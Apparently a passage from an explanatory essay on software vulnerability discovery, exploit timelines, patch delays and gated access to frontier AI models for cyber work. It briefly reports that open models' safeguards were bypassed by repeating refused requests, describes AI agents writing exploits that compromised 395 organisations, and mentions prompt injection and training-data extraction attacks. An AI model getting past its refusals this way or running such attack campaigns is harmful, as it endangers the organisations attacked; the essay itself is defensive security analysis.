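In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports of flaws to software makers. Of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had at least two independent finders before they became public. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, but only two of 57 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

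The two studies probably differ because they cover different groups of people looking for flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public researchers and use different methods. People who report flaws to Google often run similar fuzzers. Herr and colleagues included flaws that both Google's own fuzzing system and an outsider found, reasoning that attackers are likely to get a widely available tool too.

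If attackers find a flaw while it is being repaired as often as a second reporter did in that study, the 27% in the first row of the table becomes 35%. The true figure could be higher now if attackers and defenders give the same code to the same AI model. But attackers are a different group from the people who file bug reports, and nobody has measured, since AI agents became common, how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws.

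### Whether flaws run out

Fixing flaws helps more if a program has a limited number of them. Rescorla looked for signs that four operating systems were running out of flaws and found no convincing decline in new reports for three of them. Reports for the fourth declined, but there were other possible explanations.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, used more precise data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced each one, and 87 were already there when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end. Half of those found took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

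The decline could also mean that fewer people were looking for vulnerabilities, since the reports don't record how much effort went into finding them. But in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both had become more secure. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did, so the improvement seems to have come largely from repairing old code.

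Repairing only some of a program's flaws still helps. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and attackers have about a 10% chance of finding each one in a given year, so they find a new one about every five weeks. After defenders have repaired 68, attackers find one about every 16 weeks. Attacks then take more time and effort, but an attacker who needs only one flaw will usually still find it within months.

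Better tools also reveal flaws that older ones could not find. The curl project fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single release in October 2026, after years of heavy testing. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the number of flaws added to the public CVE list each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. It is hard to tell from this rise whether the number of flaws remaining in software is shrinking, because AI tools are finding old flaws while developers add new ones.

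### What changes when someone publishes an exploit

Publishing an exploit lets owners test their own systems, but it also gives attackers a working tool. Attackers don't always seem to need published exploits, though. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, found that about a third of the flaws that ransomware gangs used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The gangs must have written their own or obtained them privately.

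Most published exploits don't lead to known attacks. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* covers 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, and about 4,100 of them (19%) had public or working exploit code. Flashpoint knew of 239 flaws under attack in the same period. Even if all 239 had exploit code, known attacks would have involved only about 6% of the flaws with such code. Some published code also doesn't work, and VulnCheck noted that AI had added many faulty examples in 2025.

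These counts can't isolate the effect of publishing an exploit, because researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular products, which attackers would have wanted to exploit anyway. A better test would compare similar flaws with and without a public exploit.

Withholding an exploit now delays attackers less than it used to. In RAND's collection, professionals needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a flaw. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay for the investment firm a16z (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August 2026, one operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open model, to attack a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim within four hours of starting. They went on to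 compromise 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

AI agents may not need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw well before the public fix, from only a rough idea of what it concerned. This threatens the practice of telling a few trusted organisations about a flaw before announcing it, because one careless remark could give the flaw away.

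Defenders' own discoveries can therefore lead to attacks. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers often pointing their agents at sensitive systems.

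Leaving such flaws alone would be safer only if attackers were unlikely to find them. That may have been a reasonable assumption when a secret flaw lasted nearly seven years, but it becomes less reasonable as AI agents make flaws easier to find.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Published estimates of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities vary widely. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates an average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for earlier years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, based on VulnCheck's data.

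The table also includes estimates from Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* and from the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
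| Rapid7 | Median time until the flaw joined the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation | 1 week (2025) | 1 day (2026) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

VulnCheck's figure is so much longer partly because it includes old flaws that attackers used for the first time. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks down the 495 flaws that VulnCheck first saw under attack in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 116 of them by the day the flaw was published and another 75 within a month, but 148 (30%) took more than a year. The shop could therefore be at risk from an old copy of its photo program long after the flaw was in the headlines.

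Attackers got faster on all four measures. But the share of flaws they exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in early 2026, so in VulnCheck's data the speed-up came after publication. Google's counts show a similar pattern. It counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 8 to 11 for zero-days and, by subtraction, from about 3 to nearly 7 for flaws that already had a fix. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits.

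Owners install fixes much more slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The model allowed three months for finding, writing and installing a repair, and installation alone takes almost that long, so the real *R* is probably longer. If owners install patches at a steady rate, about 95% of them are still exposed after a week. Rapid7 found that 71% of the exploitation it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 had begun within a week of disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

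Holding back an exploit for a week after the patch would therefore protect few of these owners, mainly those who install updates within days.

Attackers ignore most flaws. Google saw them use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, although some attacks surely went unnoticed. Of the 43 serious flaws that Rapid7 saw attackers start using in the third quarter, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user. The shop's developer should first update software that strangers can reach over the Internet, preferably with automatic updates, while the rest can usually wait a little longer.

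Installing updates quickly won't always be enough. Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web language PHP, 19 minutes after its disclosure in October 2026, and Amazon had detected an attempt four days earlier. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec advises owners to assume that an attacker will get in and to limit in advance what each program and AI agent can do.

None of this settles whether the tools have helped defenders overall, because there is no figure for how many break-ins would have happened without them. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to published ones fell from 1.9% to 1.4% in a year, but it can fall just because researchers publish more flaws. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by about 12% at an annual rate, with 884 in all of 2025 and 495 in half of 2026. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery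 of flaws but no matching increase in attacks. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as part of an operation, though the true share is probably higher because attackers don't advertise their methods.

### How long gated access keeps defenders ahead

In the model, defenders do best when only they have the faster tool. Gated access is meant to create that situation for a while. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how long it lasts by comparing the best open models, which anyone can download, with leading companies' closed models on 70 short security tasks and simulated company networks.

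The open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the networks. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered, and repeating a refused request a few times was enough to get past them.

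The newest closed models have a substantial lead of four to seven months over the best open ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task that AI could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open ones can.

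Defenders also need time to repair the flaws they find. Suppose a restricted model lets them find any given flaw in four months on average, with a constant chance of discovery over time. Each repair takes three months, and attackers get an equally good model after four months. By then defenders have found 63% of the flaws but repaired only the 22% they found in the first month. With a seven-month lead, they find 83% and repair 63%. Shortening repairs by a month increases the share repaired as much as lengthening the lead by a month.

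By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's more than 23,000 findings under Project Glasswing had produced only 126 published CVE entries by mid-2026, and attackers had exploited just one of them. That is encouraging, but nobody had yet checked most of the findings, and unrepaired flaws will be easier to find once open models catch up. VulnCheck researcher Garrity thinks that for now the strongest models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

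If the same gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, open models would reach its level between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen. Anthropic's June estimate of six to twelve months would put rival models at that level between December 2026 and June 2027. Companies could maintain the lead by restricting each stronger model in turn, but the public would still get each older model's abilities a few months later.

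Gating also does little about flaws that are already public. The operator who broke into 395 organisations needed only an open model and two published flaws. Attacks of that kind grew fastest in Google's data, and installing updates sooner is the best protection against them. Gated access is more useful for finding unknown flaws in software that many people depend on, if the maintainers can keep up.

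### AI applications and weaknesses that nobody can close

The race model applies to much of the software around an AI model. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for building and coordinating AI agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. Attackers have so far exploited only a handful. Developers can repair these flaws like any others, so a tool that finds them before attackers do is as useful here as in other software.

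In the mathematical model, searching faster does not help defenders with many weaknesses in the AI model itself. If nobody can repair a weakness, *R* is infinite, *e*^(−*aR*) is zero, and attackers are certain to find it eventually. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier misidentify them. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade with little progress on preventing them.

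Ordinary security also has a few problems with no general fix, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that networks use to tell each other how to route Internet traffic. The industry blocks known attacks where it can, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, along with designs that stay safe when the model misbehaves. They also suggest waiting longer before disclosing AI weaknesses, because publishing one gives attackers a method when owners have no patch to install.

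A fix at one company may not reach others. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI patched the flaw after they reported it. Google later released models with the same weakness. A shared test in a public tool such as garak could prevent some of these repeats, because every company could run it before release. Attackers could run it too, but they gain less from a known attack if companies have already tested for it.

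Wider access can also help attackers enough to cancel out a developer's improvements. Suppose testing helps the shop's developer cut the success rate of prompt injections from 5% to 0.5%, while free tools let attackers make 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000. Fifty attacks succeed both before and after these changes. The testing helped, since 500 would have succeeded without it, but customers are no safer than before the tools arrived.

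Limiting the assistant's access in ordinary code avoids this problem, because extra attempts can't extract data that the assistant never receives.
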